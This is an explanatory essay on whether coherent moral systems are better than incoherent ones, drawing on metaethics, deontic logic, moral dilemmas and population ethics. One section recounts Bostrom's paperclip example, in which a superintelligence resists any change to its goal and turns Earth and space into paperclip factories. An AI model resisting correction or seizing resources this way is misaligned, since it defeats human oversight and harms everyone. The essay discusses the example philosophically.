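# Whether coherent moral systems are better than incoherent ones, and what that judgement presupposes

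## The claim and the terms needed to examine it

A moral system is a set of moral claims or principles that its holder uses to tell right from wrong and better from worse. Utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, is a tidy example, while the mix of rules, loyalties and gut reactions that most people live by is untidy. Moral philosophers tend to prefer tidy systems. They look for contradictions and treat them as defects, and they like a system's principles to support one another and to cover the cases that come up. A system is consistent if it has no contradictions, and coherent if, to some degree, its claims also support one another and cover the cases that come up.

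Many people who think that no moral system is true still prefer coherent systems to incoherent ones. But if nothing in morality is objectively correct, the demand for coherence looks like one more taste, no better grounded than the view that only paperclips matter. In a passage quoted in Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who shared their view, asked what is so bad about inconsistency. Believers in moral truth can reply that an inconsistent morality is not true. Bennett thought that everyone else "must answer differently", but it isn't obvious what their answer would be.

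What the first person asserts is the ranking claim: other things equal, a coherent moral system is better than an incoherent one.

### Other things equal

The opening clause limits the ranking claim to moral systems that differ in coherence and in nothing else of importance. Someone who accepts the claim therefore does not have to prefer a slaveholder's perfectly consistent code to a kind neighbour's muddled principles.

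Moral systems that differ only in coherence are hard to find. A woman might believe that lying is always wrong and also that she should lie to save a life. To remove the contradiction, she has to give up or amend one of these beliefs, which changes the content of her morality as well as its coherence. If she keeps the ban on lying and lets someone die for it, most people would say that her morality has got worse. So it is sensible to read the ranking claim as meaning that coherence counts in a system's favour, at least enough to break ties, but that other features can outweigh it.

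How much coherence counts is a separate question. Zhao calls an approach "radical moral theorizing" if it gives consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth so much weight that a theorist will often reject ordinary moral judgements to get them. A person can accept the ranking claim and still think it absurd to reject those judgements for this reason. W. D. Ross, who held that people have several distinct kinds of duty with no single principle underneath, could dislike contradictions and still write that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic".

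### Four ways of being better

"Better" can mean at least four things in the ranking claim, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

- Likelier to be true: a witness who puts the suspect in Leeds and in Cardiff at nine o'clock has said something false, and so, if there are moral facts, has a moralist who calls the same act both right and wrong.
- More useful to live by: a nurse whose principles both require and forbid telling a patient the diagnosis gets no help from them.
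- More rational to hold: someone who believes that every promise binds, and that her promise to her brother doesn't, seems to have slipped in her thinking, whatever the truth about promises.
- Morally better in what it leads people to do: a man who condemns Jane for breaking a promise and excuses Tom for the same thing, an example Zhao uses, treats Jane unfairly.

A system can be better in one of these senses and worse in another. A fanatic's code, for example, may be easy to apply but lead him to do terrible things. The person making the claim also has to assume different things depending on which sense she means. If she means that coherent systems are more likely to be true, she has to assume there is a moral truth for them to match, which the first person in the dispute seems to have given up. If she means that they lead people to act better, she has to judge those acts by her own moral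 view, so her ranking of moral systems isn't neutral between them.

Zhao similarly divides the possible reasons for wanting coherence into reasons of truth, practical reasons and moral reasons, and adds personal preference. Bennett traced his own taste for general principles to a wish to be "whole and interconnected in my person". That may explain why Bennett sought coherence, but it gives people with other tastes no reason to follow him, and the second person already suspected that the preference for coherence was only a taste. Zhao does not list rationality separately, so his doubts about the other reasons do not directly apply to the idea that incoherence is a fault in thinking.

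### What "torture is wrong" might amount to

The senses of "better" a person can use depend on what she thinks moral claims are. Metaethics studies this question, and its main positions are easiest to tell apart by how their holders interpret the sentence "torture is wrong".

Philosophers who think the sentence "Torture is wrong" is true disagree about what kind of truth it is. *Moral Anti-Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a diamond. The diamond would consist of carbon even if everyone thought otherwise, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. Robust moral realists hold that the wrongness of torture is like the carbon, in that torture would still be wrong if every human being came to approve of it. Minimal moral realism, which robust realists also accept, is the weaker view that some moral claims are true in a more than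 trivial sense. It leaves open whether their truth is like the carbon or like the price.

Error theorists deny even the weaker view. They agree with realists that a person who says "torture is wrong" is trying to state a fact, but they think she fails because nothing has the property of wrongness. The encyclopedia compares this view to atheism. An atheist takes "God loves you" to be an attempt to state a truth, but thinks the world lacks what would make it true. An error theorist can loathe torture and campaign against it without thinking that her loathing matches a moral fact.

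Expressivists think the sentence expresses an attitude or a plan, here opposition to torture, rather than trying to state a fact. A. J. Ayer gave an early, blunt version of this view, comparing the claim that stealing money is wrong to saying "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval. Expressivism belongs to a wider family of views called non-cognitivism. *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that non-cognitivists take the states of mind behind moral sentences to resemble desire or approval more than belief. On Ayer's version, it is hard to see how two moral claims could contradict each other, since exclamations can't.

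Quasi-realists, among them Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, are expressivists who try to show that they can still talk about morality in the ordinary way. A quasi-realist will agree that it is true that torture is wrong. But on her account, "it is true that torture is wrong" means no more than "torture is wrong", which expresses an attitude. This is why the definition of minimal moral realism includes the words "in a more than trivial sense". Without them, anyone willing to put "it is true that" in front of her moral opinions would count as a realist. According to *Moral Realism* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the quasi-realist also differs from the realist in denying that moral facts explain anything.

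Constructivists think that "torture is wrong" can be true, and that it is true because it follows from a practical standpoint, such as an agent's own values once she has made them coherent. They disagree about whose standpoint can make it true. *Constructivism in Metaethics*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, with Sharon Street, who follows Hume. Korsgaard holds that every agent who reasons correctly arrives at the same basic moral reasons, wherever she starts. Street thinks the starting point makes a large difference. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who values torturing people for fun above everything else, might have no reason to stop. Coherence therefore matters more to constructivists than to anyone else in the debate, because they think it is part of what makes a normative claim true.

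Constructivism is also where the labels cause the most confusion. Zhao counts constructivists as realists because he uses "realism" for any view on which there are moral truths in a demanding sense of "truth", including truths that depend on minds. Street counts them as anti-realists. Adapting a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, she asks whether people value things because the things are valuable, or whether things are valuable because people value them. On her account, realists choose the first answer and constructivists the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also classes constructivists as anti-realists when it defines realism in the traditional way, as robust realism.

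This difference in usage matters for reading Zhao, who argues that the most natural case for theory-building in ethics needs realism. He means something much weaker by "realism" than Street does, and a constructivist could supply it. A reader who has Street's usage in mind will wrongly take him to mean that the case needs moral facts independent of everyone's attitudes.

The opening dispute has the same ambiguity. The first person says that no morality is objectively correct. Strictly, she has denied only robust realism, so she might be a constructivist who thinks that many moral claims are true, or she might be an error theorist or an expressivist. The term "moral anti-realism" is best kept for the stronger position, the denial of minimal moral realism, because people who hold it have more difficulty with the ranking claim. A constructivist can still say that incoherent moralities get something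 wrong about moral truth, but an error theorist can't say that they do worse than coherent ones in this respect, because she thinks that both fail.

### Where the paperclips come from

Bostrom (2003) introduced the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to warn readers against assuming that an artificial mind would have human motives. He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He chose the goal because it was "completely arbitrary". Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers give a superintelligence this goal by mistake, and it starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

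Bostrom's machine has a goal, but he says nothing to suggest that it thinks anyone else ought to share it. The second person in the dispute needs a moral system that applies to other people too. Paperclip morality is such a system. Its only principle is that there should be as many paperclips as possible, and anyone who holds it will blame other people for wasting wire. This principle needs some interpretation. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count, and whether a clip twenty nanometres long does, though it could never hold paper. For the challenge to get started, it is enough that someone could answer such questions one way or another.

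The idea behind the example is much older. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He argued that a belief can be false because it represents the world, whereas a passion, which for him includes desires as well as emotions, represents nothing and so can't be false. A man's anger is no more about how things stand than his thirst is, or his being over five feet tall. Hume thought people could call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgement and not in the passion. On this account, someone who loves paperclips, and is right about where steel comes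 from and how to bend it, is not unreasonable in either sense.

If the argument works, the preference is not contrary to reason. It may be worse than other preferences, though, and a person who cares about things besides reason can still object to it. The argument is also a problem for the defender of coherence. Hume's short list of faults does not include a clash between two passions, and a few lines later he says that preferring what he acknowledges to be his lesser good is just as little contrary to reason. So the second person can use Hume both to defend the lover of paperclips against the charge of irrationality and to ask why incoherent values should be irrational either.

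### A rival morality and a rival yardstick

"Someone could as well say that only paperclips matter" can mean two different things.

If paperclip morality, whose one principle is to make as many paperclips as possible, counts as a competitor to ordinary moralities, then the claim that coherent moral systems are better, other things equal, may favour the wrong side. A single principle leaves little room for contradiction, whereas common morality has many kinds of duty, and they conflict all the time. If coherence is what makes a morality good, paperclip morality looks better than the morality of nearly everyone alive. The "other things equal" clause gives some protection, because the two systems differ in more than coherence. But the anti-realist then has to say which of the other differences count against paperclip morality, and on what grounds.

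The sentence can also be used to propose a standard that competes with coherence. The paperclip standard is the rule that one moral system is better than another if its adoption leads to more paperclips. A person who uses this standard need not recommend paperclip morality to anyone. If factories run best when workers believe in honesty, thrift and kindness to colleagues, she will rank that conventional morality highest. She would rank a contradictory morality higher still if adopting it led to even more paperclips. She asks the defender of coherence why his standard deserves more respect than hers.

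An answer to one of these challenges can leave the other unanswered. If someone proved that paperclip morality is incoherent, the person with the paperclip standard could accept the proof and keep her standard, since she never used coherence to rank anything. Suppose someone proved instead that coherence is not an arbitrary standard, perhaps because nobody can have values without caring about it. The paperclip standard would then no longer be an equal rival, but paperclip morality would be unharmed. The proof might even help it by strengthening the test on which a one-principle morality seems to do so well.

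## What makes a moral system coherent or incoherent

### What follows from a contradiction

A person who thinks that lying is always wrong, but that she should lie to save a life, contradicts herself, because if she should tell that lie, lying is not always wrong. In classical logic, which introductory courses teach, this is much worse than a single mistake, because any claim can be proved in four lines from a claim and its denial.

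1. Lying is always wrong.
2. Lying is not always wrong.
3. Either lying is always wrong or torture is permissible. (This follows from line 1, because an "either/or" claim is true if one of its halves is true.)
4. Torture is permissible. (Line 2 rules out the first half of line 3, which leaves the other half.)

The same steps can prove "torture is forbidden" or "everyone must make paperclips". For any q, p implies "p or q", and "p or q" together with not-p implies q. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. If it holds, a moral system that contains p and not-p both permits and forbids everything.

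The classical rule that a contradiction implies everything proves too much to justify ranking coherent moralities above incoherent ones. All inconsistent systems would have exactly the same implications, so a kind neighbour who has contradicted herself about lying would share a morality with a slaveholder who has contradicted himself about property. Yet the neighbour never infers that torture is permissible, and her friends can predict quite well what she will condemn.

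Some logicians think the fault lies in the logic, so they use paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. One way to build such a logic is to allow a claim to be both true and false. Suppose "lying is always wrong" is both. Then line 2 is true, and so is line 3, because its first half is true. But "torture is permissible" may be only false, so the step to line 4 can lead from truths to a falsehood, and these logicians reject it.

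Vaz and Maruchi (2025), in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, apply logics of this kind to obligations, an approach that Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli began in 1986. In the system Vaz and Maruchi prefer, someone can have a duty to do something and a duty not to do it without having a duty to do everything else. The system includes a symbol that marks an action as free from dilemma. If a person applies the symbol to an action about which her duties conflict, it follows that she has a duty to do everything.

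If we reject explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails every claim, then a contradiction undermines only part of a moral system. A woman with contradictory views about lying to save a life has no usable view on that question, but she can still oppose torture. The more questions the contradiction affects, the worse her system is than a repaired one. This fits the view that coherence is only one of several merits by which to rank moral systems. Someone who keeps classical logic, and therefore explosion, can say much the same if she distinguishes what people accept from everything that follows from it.

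Sometimes a contradiction comes from the logic used to formalise a morality, not from the morality itself. Vaz and Maruchi discuss an example by Roderick Chisholm. A man ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. This morality isn't odd, but on the usual formalisation, standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation) yields both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. Vaz and Maruchi think a paraconsistent logic is the wrong solution here because the example contains no real conflict of duties, and they would keep it for cases that do.

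### When duties clash

*Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) describes a simple conflict. Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at the gym at seven, and the two places are far apart. If promises bind, she ought to be at the airport and she ought to be at the gym.

These two claims do not contradict each other. The denial of "Mary ought to be at the airport" is "it is not the case that Mary ought to be at the airport", which nobody has asserted. The claims lead to a contradiction only when combined with two further principles. The agglomeration principle is that a person who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. The second principle is that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person is able to do whatever she ought to do. The argument runs as follows.

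1. Mary ought to be at the airport at seven.
2. Mary ought to be at the gym at seven.
3. She can't be at both.
4. She ought to be at both. (From 1 and 2, by agglomeration.)
5. It is not the case that she ought to be at both. (From 3, because "ought" implies "can".)

Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to reject one of the two principles or deny that Mary really has both duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* says that Kant, Mill and Ross assumed that an adequate moral theory does not allow genuine dilemmas. They would therefore have denied that she really has both duties.

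Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), he argued that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who discovers that two of his beliefs conflict drops one as false and has no reason to miss it, but someone who can have only one of two things he wants may go on wanting the other. Williams thought duties can persist in the same way, so Mary can decide to go to the airport and still feel obliged to keep the promise she is breaking.

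He also thought that such conflicts come from the facts and not from logic. In a passage that Beirlaen quotes, he sets aside the man who thinks he ought not to go in for any blood sport, as such, and ought to go foxhunting, as such. That man could not satisfy both principles in any conceivable world, whereas Mary could keep both promises if the gym were next to the airport. Agamemnon seems to have a duty to kill his daughter and a duty not to, but Williams redescribes the case so that he ought to further the expedition to Troy and ought to refrain from killing. Agamemnon could do both if a goddess weren't holding up his fleet.

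Williams argues against agglomeration on the grounds that people in these situations don't follow it in their thinking. Mary thinks she ought to keep each promise, but she doesn't think she ought to keep both. In the same way, she can keep either promise but not both.

Regret gives Williams's picture much of its appeal, but it is weaker evidence for that picture than it looks. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on an outweighed reason. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) argues that a person can owe an apology even for doing the right thing. Mary may owe the friend at the gym an apology even if she was right to go to the airport, so owing it doesn't prove that she would have done wrong whatever she did.

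Dropping agglomeration altogether also has a drawback, which Beirlaen illustrates with a case from the philosopher John Horty. The law requires Smith to fight in the army or do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Plainly he ought to do alternative service, but reaching that conclusion requires combining the two duties into a single duty to fight-or-serve and not fight. Beirlaen proposes to keep agglomeration for duties that a person can fulfil together. Smith's duties then combine but Mary's don't, though hers would if her airport meeting were at ten.

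The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, sets out another argument against genuine dilemmas, which doesn't use agglomeration. If Mary is at the gym at seven, she isn't at the airport. Suppose that whatever inevitably comes with doing one's duty is itself a duty. Then, since she ought to be at the gym, she ought not to be at the airport. But she also ought to be at the airport, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden, which hardly anyone accepts. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the supposition, and the Good Samaritan paradox gives them some independent support. One can help a robbery victim only if there has been a robbery, but even if one ought to help, it doesn't follow that the robbery ought to have happened.

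### Rules that everyone could obey somewhere

Ruth Barcan Marcus based a definition of consistency on the idea that moral conflicts come from the facts. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, she called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. By this definition, the two principles about blood sports are inconsistent, but Mary's rule about promises is consistent, because there could be a world in which nobody ever makes promises that overlap. The code of a criminal defence lawyer who must keep her clients' secrets and tell the court when they commit perjury is also consistent, because in a world of honest clients she could always do both.

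Common morality easily passes Marcus's test for consistency, however often its duties conflict. So paperclip morality, with its single principle, is no more consistent than common morality in Marcus's sense. If it is more coherent, it must be so in a stronger sense.

There are reasons to want a stronger test of coherence than whether all of a system's rules could be followed in some possible world. A lawyer whose client has just lied on the stand isn't helped by knowing that her duties wouldn't conflict if clients never lied. Theories that allow dilemmas fail to be "uniquely action-guiding", in the encyclopedia's phrase, because they recommend incompatible actions in the same situation.

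Ranking the rules by importance would settle some of these conflicts, but it can't settle a conflict that comes from a single rule, because a rule can't outrank itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Her duty to protect her children requires her to save each of them, and she can't save both. Those who deny that there are real moral dilemmas reply that her duty is to save one child or the other. People say the same of a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers, and few of them think he does wrong whichever he saves. This reply removes the contradiction by denying that Sophie has a separate duty to save each child. Whether she has those separate duties is a moral question that logic can't answer.

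### Why one principle seems to do better than many

In *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, Sayre-McCord (1985) proposes that a moral theory is coherent only if it meets three conditions, which include giving an answer in every case.

- Consistency: its principles don't conflict, even in principle.
- Connectedness: justifications link all its principles. Each principle justifies another or gets its justification from another, and no group of principles floats free of the rest.
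- Completeness: it provides an answer to every moral question that it recognises as legitimate.

His consistency condition is stricter than Marcus's. A theory whose only principle is "always keep your promises" passes her test because promises never clash in at least one world, but it fails his because they do clash in worlds like Mary's.

He thinks utilitarianism meets all three conditions. Its one first principle is to maximise the good. When honesty and kindness conflict, the utilitarian settles the matter by asking which would do more good. The same principle explains why honesty and kindness matter at all, so no value is unconnected to the rest. It also applies to every choice, which makes the theory complete, though some of its answers may be hard to accept.

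Suppose a theorist starts instead, as Ross did, from several independent duties that can conflict, such as keeping promises and preventing harm. If he has no rule for such conflicts, his theory isn't consistent in Sayre-McCord's sense. If he says that preventing harm comes first and that no reason can be given for this, nothing else in the theory justifies the ranking, so the theory lacks connectedness. If he gives a reason, for instance that preventing harm does more good, then doing good becomes the first principle and the duties are no longer independent. He could also try to word the duties so that they never apply at the same time, but Sayre-McCord answers that such a list is equivalent to one long principle.

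Sayre-McCord's definition of coherence doesn't exclude theories that he rightly calls gimmicky. A theorist can take any list of duties, add an arbitrary ranking, join everything with "and", and call the result a single principle. The result is automatically connected by his account, and a thorough enough ranking would also make it consistent and complete, which meets all three of his conditions. Such theories don't explain why one duty outranks another, such as why preventing harm comes before keeping promises. Sayre-McCord suggests that the wish to understand may account for much of coherence's appeal.

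All three conditions concern how principles relate to each other, so a theory can meet them without yielding a single verdict that anyone finds attractive, as Sayre-McCord himself says. Completeness is also easy to achieve, because a theory only has to answer the questions it recognises. A theory that admits no moral questions except those about paperclips has fewer to answer than Ross's. Sayre-McCord also argues that theorists should not demand coherence of the theories they work with, but that argument depends on how coherence relates to truth.

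### Rules at odds with their own purpose

A theory can have one basic principle and still seem incoherent. Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would produce the most happiness if people generally complied with them. Suppose "keep your promises" is one of these rules, but breaking a particular promise would make everyone happier. The rule utilitarian still says to keep it. J. J. C. Smart called this "rule worship" and complained that it was incoherent to follow a rule when doing so brings less happiness, if happiness is the only point of the rule.

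The rule utilitarian insists on following the rule even in cases where the reason for having it seems not to apply. The theory can have this fault without contradiction, even if its rules never conflict and it has an answer for every case. Connectedness, as Sayre-McCord defines it, doesn't obviously rule out this fault, because the principle about happiness does justify the rule as a general practice.

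In *The Incoherence Objection in Moral Theory*, Wiland (2010) assumes for the sake of argument that Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism has some force, and argues that the same objection threatens some theories that don't aim at good consequences. The objection doesn't apply to someone who uses rules as a practical guide because she calculates badly under pressure, since she still thinks the best act is the right one. Nor does Wiland direct it at versions of rule utilitarianism, such as Brad Hooker's, in which the rules' value doesn't come only from the usefulness of general compliance. So a rule utilitarian can escape the charge of incoherence, but only by giving up the view that rules matter just because general compliance with them is useful.

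### Attitudes that fit the world together

Theories and rules can be incoherent, and so can people. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) offers a general account of incoherence in a person's attitudes. On this account, a belief fits the world if it is true, and an intention fits if the person does what she intends. A set of attitudes is coherent if there is a logically possible world in which the person has all of them and they all fit.

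Suppose that Mary intends to go to the airport, intends to go to the gym, and believes that she can't do both. Her attitudes are incoherent because there is no possible world in which she carries out both intentions and her belief is true. The person must also have the same attitudes in that possible world, a requirement that covers cases where an intention is missing. Suppose a woman intends to officiate at a friend's wedding and believes that she won't be able to unless she now intends to get ordained, but she doesn't intend to. In any world where she officiates and her belief is true, she has the intention that she actually lacks, so her present attitudes are incoherent.

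Like Marcus's definition, the 2023 account requires a possible world in which everything works out. But Marcus applies this test to rules, while the 2023 account applies it to a person's whole state of mind, including her beliefs about the facts. So Mary's rule about promises can be consistent while her plans for the evening are not.

If Mary has no plans yet, and believes only that she ought to keep each promise and that she can't keep both, we can't use the account to judge whether she is coherent until we know whether all these beliefs could be true together. Williams and his opponents disagree about whether they could.

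The account goes beyond Hume in its treatment of desires, because his list of faults left out clashes between passions. A man at a party may want to leave because he needs sleep and want to stay because he is having fun. These desires are coherent, because in some possible world he gets both sleep and fun. But if he has an all-things-considered desire to leave and another to stay, no possible world could satisfy both, so his desires are incoherent even though neither is false.

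The joint satisfiability account doesn't classify one familiar kind of inner conflict as incoherent. Suppose a woman believes that she ought to apologise but intends not to. Her belief could be true while she carries out her intention, so her attitudes count as coherent. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* offers two replies. She may be failing to respond to her reasons, which is a different fault from incoherence. Or judging that one ought to apologise may partly be intending to, in which case she has two intentions that she can't both carry out. The second reply suits expressivists who think that moral judgements express plans.

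### Three worlds and no way to keep every verdict

Moral systems rarely contain an explicit contradiction. More often, they contain several attractive claims that turn out to be incompatible when compared. The following example is a version of a puzzle Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A life at welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, so every life in these three worlds is worth living.

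| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | the same 100 at 11, and 300 more at 2 | 1,700 | 4.25 |
| B | the 400 people of A+, all at 5 | 2,000 | 5 |

A+ seems better than A. The original 100 people gain, the other 300 have lives worth living that they would otherwise not have had, and it is hard to find anyone with a complaint.

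B seems better than A+. The same 400 people exist in both, and B has higher total and average welfare and no inequality. The 100 best off lose 6 each, but the other 300, who had much less, gain 3 each.

A seems better than B, because everyone in A has a life twice as good as anyone's in B. Adding people doesn't seem to make up for halving the quality of every life.

These three judgements contradict each other only if "better than" is transitive, which means that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, so B would have to be better than A. But A was supposed to be better than B, and nothing can be both better and worse than the same thing.

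Someone could give up the claim that A+ is better than A. She might judge worlds by average welfare, which falls from 10 in A to 4.25 in A+. But then, in a world of 100 people in agony at −10, creating another 100 at −8 would be an improvement, because it would raise the average to −9. Or she might subtract some level, say 5, from the welfare of each life and add up the results. A then scores 500, B scores 0 and A+ scores −300, so A ranks highest. But adding 600 people at 2 would lower the total by 1,800, while adding 100 people at −10 would lower it by only 1,500. She would have to say that it is better to add the 100 people in agony than the 600 whose lives are worth living.

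If she gives up the claim that B is better than A+, she has to defend preserving the advantages of the 100 at the expense of 300 people who are far worse off. She could hold that the best things in life are possible at 11 but not at 5, and that no number of smaller gains makes up for losing them. That is a recognisable view, but it requires a large sacrifice from the people at 2.

She could also accept that B is better than A, but the conclusions get harder to accept as the argument is repeated. The same two steps lead from B to a world of 1,600 people at 2.5, and each further round quadruples the population and halves everyone's welfare. After ten rounds from A, there are about 105 million people at roughly 0.01, with lives barely worth living, and she has to call their world better than A. Parfit named this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

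Each of these repairs can be part of a consistent view. To be consistent, she has to give something up, but consistency alone doesn't determine what, and people who start from the same three verdicts can end up with quite different moralities.

Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), questions whether "better than" is transitive. It would have to be if each world had a fixed degree of goodness, like a height. But Temkin suggests that what matters in comparing two outcomes may depend on which two they are. The inequality in A+ seems harmless compared with A, because it arises only from the existence of extra people and makes nobody worse off. Compared with B, where the same people could all have had 5, it looks like a serious fault. If such shifts are legitimate, all three verdicts can be true. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* classes circular preferences as incoherent because none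 of the six ways of ranking three unequal things makes every preference correct. But all six rankings are transitive, so Temkin could reply that they leave out the possibility in dispute.

Giving up transitivity also causes problems. People rely on it whenever they compare options two at a time and keep the winner, and someone with circular preferences might even pay for a series of trades that returns her to the option she started with. If she has to choose among all three worlds at once, whichever she picks is worse than another she could have had. She has avoided contradiction, but her comparisons don't tell her which world to choose. Unless she adds a further rule for such choices, her system lacks the completeness that Sayre-McCord's definition requires.

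## Whether coherence makes a moral system more likely to be true

If there are moral facts, they can't contradict each other, because reality contains no contradictions. Zhao treats this as the obvious reason to want consistent theories. Someone who thinks that lying is always wrong, and also that she should lie to save a life, must be wrong about at least one of these, and others can know this without knowing anything about the ethics of lying.

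The argument applies only to real contradictions. Mary, who promised to meet two friends in different places at seven, has conflicting duties. But if Williams was right, she doesn't contradict herself, and the moral facts could be exactly as she believes.

### How much a contradiction proves

A contradiction proves that some part of a moral system is false. The system may still be mostly true, and more accurate than a consistent one, since a slaveholder's code can be free of contradictions and wrong on every point.

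Suppose a careful woman holds 100 moral claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, and suppose that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of another. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. She does this sum and adds one more claim, that at least one of the other hundred is false. This new claim is probably true, at about 63%, but it makes her system inconsistent, because if the first hundred claims are true then the last one isn't. The chance that everything she believes is true has fallen from 37% to zero. Yet the number of truths she can expect to hold has gone up, from 99 to about 99.6. (Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the author who believes every sentence in her book and apologises in the preface for the mistakes that must be in it.)

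Her neighbour holds 100 claims that are consistent with each other but have only a 60% chance each of being true. He can expect 60 of them to be true, and the chance that all of them are is about one in 15 billion trillion. Her inconsistent system has no chance of being wholly true, so his ranks above hers by that measure, but nobody who wanted to know right from wrong would choose his over hers.

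If a person believes a plain contradiction, such as that lying is always wrong and that it isn't, one of her two beliefs must be true and the other false. If she drops one at random, she may keep the false one. By noticing the contradiction, she learns that she has made a mistake and roughly where it is, but her system gets closer to the truth only if she then works out which belief is false.

### When agreement is evidence

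Coherence includes mutual support as well as consistency, and mutual support can be evidence of truth. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) imagines a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four each report a different number. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be fairly sure that the two who agree are right. If the witnesses had picked six-character numbers at random, the chance of any two picking the same wrong one would have been about one in 145 million.

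Huemer thinks coherence can help show which moral intuitions are accurate. By intuitions he means what seems right before any reasoning. Even if only a third of them were accurate, those would tend to fit together, while the mistaken ones would mostly fail to fit with them or with each other. Someone who found one large coherent group among her intuitions, and no other group nearly as large, would have some reason to trust that group.

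The detective's inference works only if his witnesses do better than chance, though they needn't be right most of the time, and haven't agreed on a story beforehand. The second condition is harder to verify in ethics. People raised in slaveholding societies could have intuitions about slavery that fitted together very well because they had all learned them from the same teachers. Huemer accepts that culture, evolution and self-interest each push intuitions in a particular direction, and he would discount intuitions that these influences could explain. So we have to rule out other explanations for agreement among intuitions before we can count it as evidence.

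If nothing else supports a moral system, its coherence is no evidence that it is true. A novelist could invent a perfectly coherent morality for another planet. Sayre-McCord, in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory*, agrees that coherence alone is no reason to think beliefs true, but he also holds that a person's moral beliefs are justified to the extent that they cohere with everything else she believes. These views are compatible because, on his account, her evidence for a belief consists of her other beliefs, and coherence is a measure of how much they support it, not further evidence.

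He gives the example of a man who shares many beliefs with a utilitarian but also thinks that wilful murder is always wrong and that a sadist's pleasures are worthless. This man can admit that the utilitarian's system is more coherent than his own and still be justified in rejecting it, because some of his beliefs count against it.

### One principle or ten duties

Two witnesses clearly agree if they report the same licence number. But a person's intuitions about injury and about broken promises concern different things, so they support each other only if something connects them, such as a principle that explains both. Zhao argues that a realist often has reason to believe such a principle exists.

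Zhao starts with a defence of simple explanations in science. He takes it from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who based it on an argument by Hans Reichenbach. If two students hand in exactly the same essay, it's much more likely that they worked together than that each happened to write it alone, because a single cause makes the match likely while separate causes make it almost impossible.

A moral theory needs to explain why acts such as injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return a kindness are wrong. A pluralist such as Ross explains this by separate duties that don't derive from anything more basic. The rival explanation is that all these acts are wrong because they share some feature, perhaps that they cause suffering.

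Suppose there are n possible duties. If they are independent, each may or may not be a real duty, so there are 2^n possible sets of moral facts. If a single feature settles everything, and there are m candidates for it, there are only m possible sets. With ten duties and four candidate features:

- On the pluralist hypothesis there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of facts, so the chance of getting the actual one is 1/1,024.
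- On the single-principle hypothesis there are 4 possible sets, so the chance is 1/4.

The single principle makes the actual facts 256 times as likely as pluralism does. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, we multiply our earlier odds by this number. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally probable should now favour a single principle by 256 to 1. Someone who first thought pluralism 100 times as probable should now favour a single principle by about 2.6 to 1. Someone who first thought pluralism 1,000 times as probable should still favour it, by about 4 to 1.

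The figure of 1/1,024 assumes that a pluralist starts by giving each of the ten duties a 50% chance of being real. Many pluralists would say that injuring people was always likely to be wrong. If each duty had a 90% chance of being real, the chance that all ten are real would be about 35%, which is higher than the single principle's 25%. Zhao could ask why injury was always likely to be wrong. If the pluralist answers that it hurts, he is close to appealing to suffering, the feature that his opponent thinks explains everything. But he may have a different answer for each duty, such as that injury hurts and that a broken promise betrays someone's trust, and then his confidence would not depend on a common principle.

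The 1/4 depends on how many candidate features there are. If there were 1,024, the single principle would lose its advantage. It's easy to add candidates, because for any list of duties there is an artificial feature that fits it, such as "being an injury or a broken promise or an act of ingratitude". To keep the number small, we have to exclude such features as too contrived, so the argument already depends on some preference for simple features.

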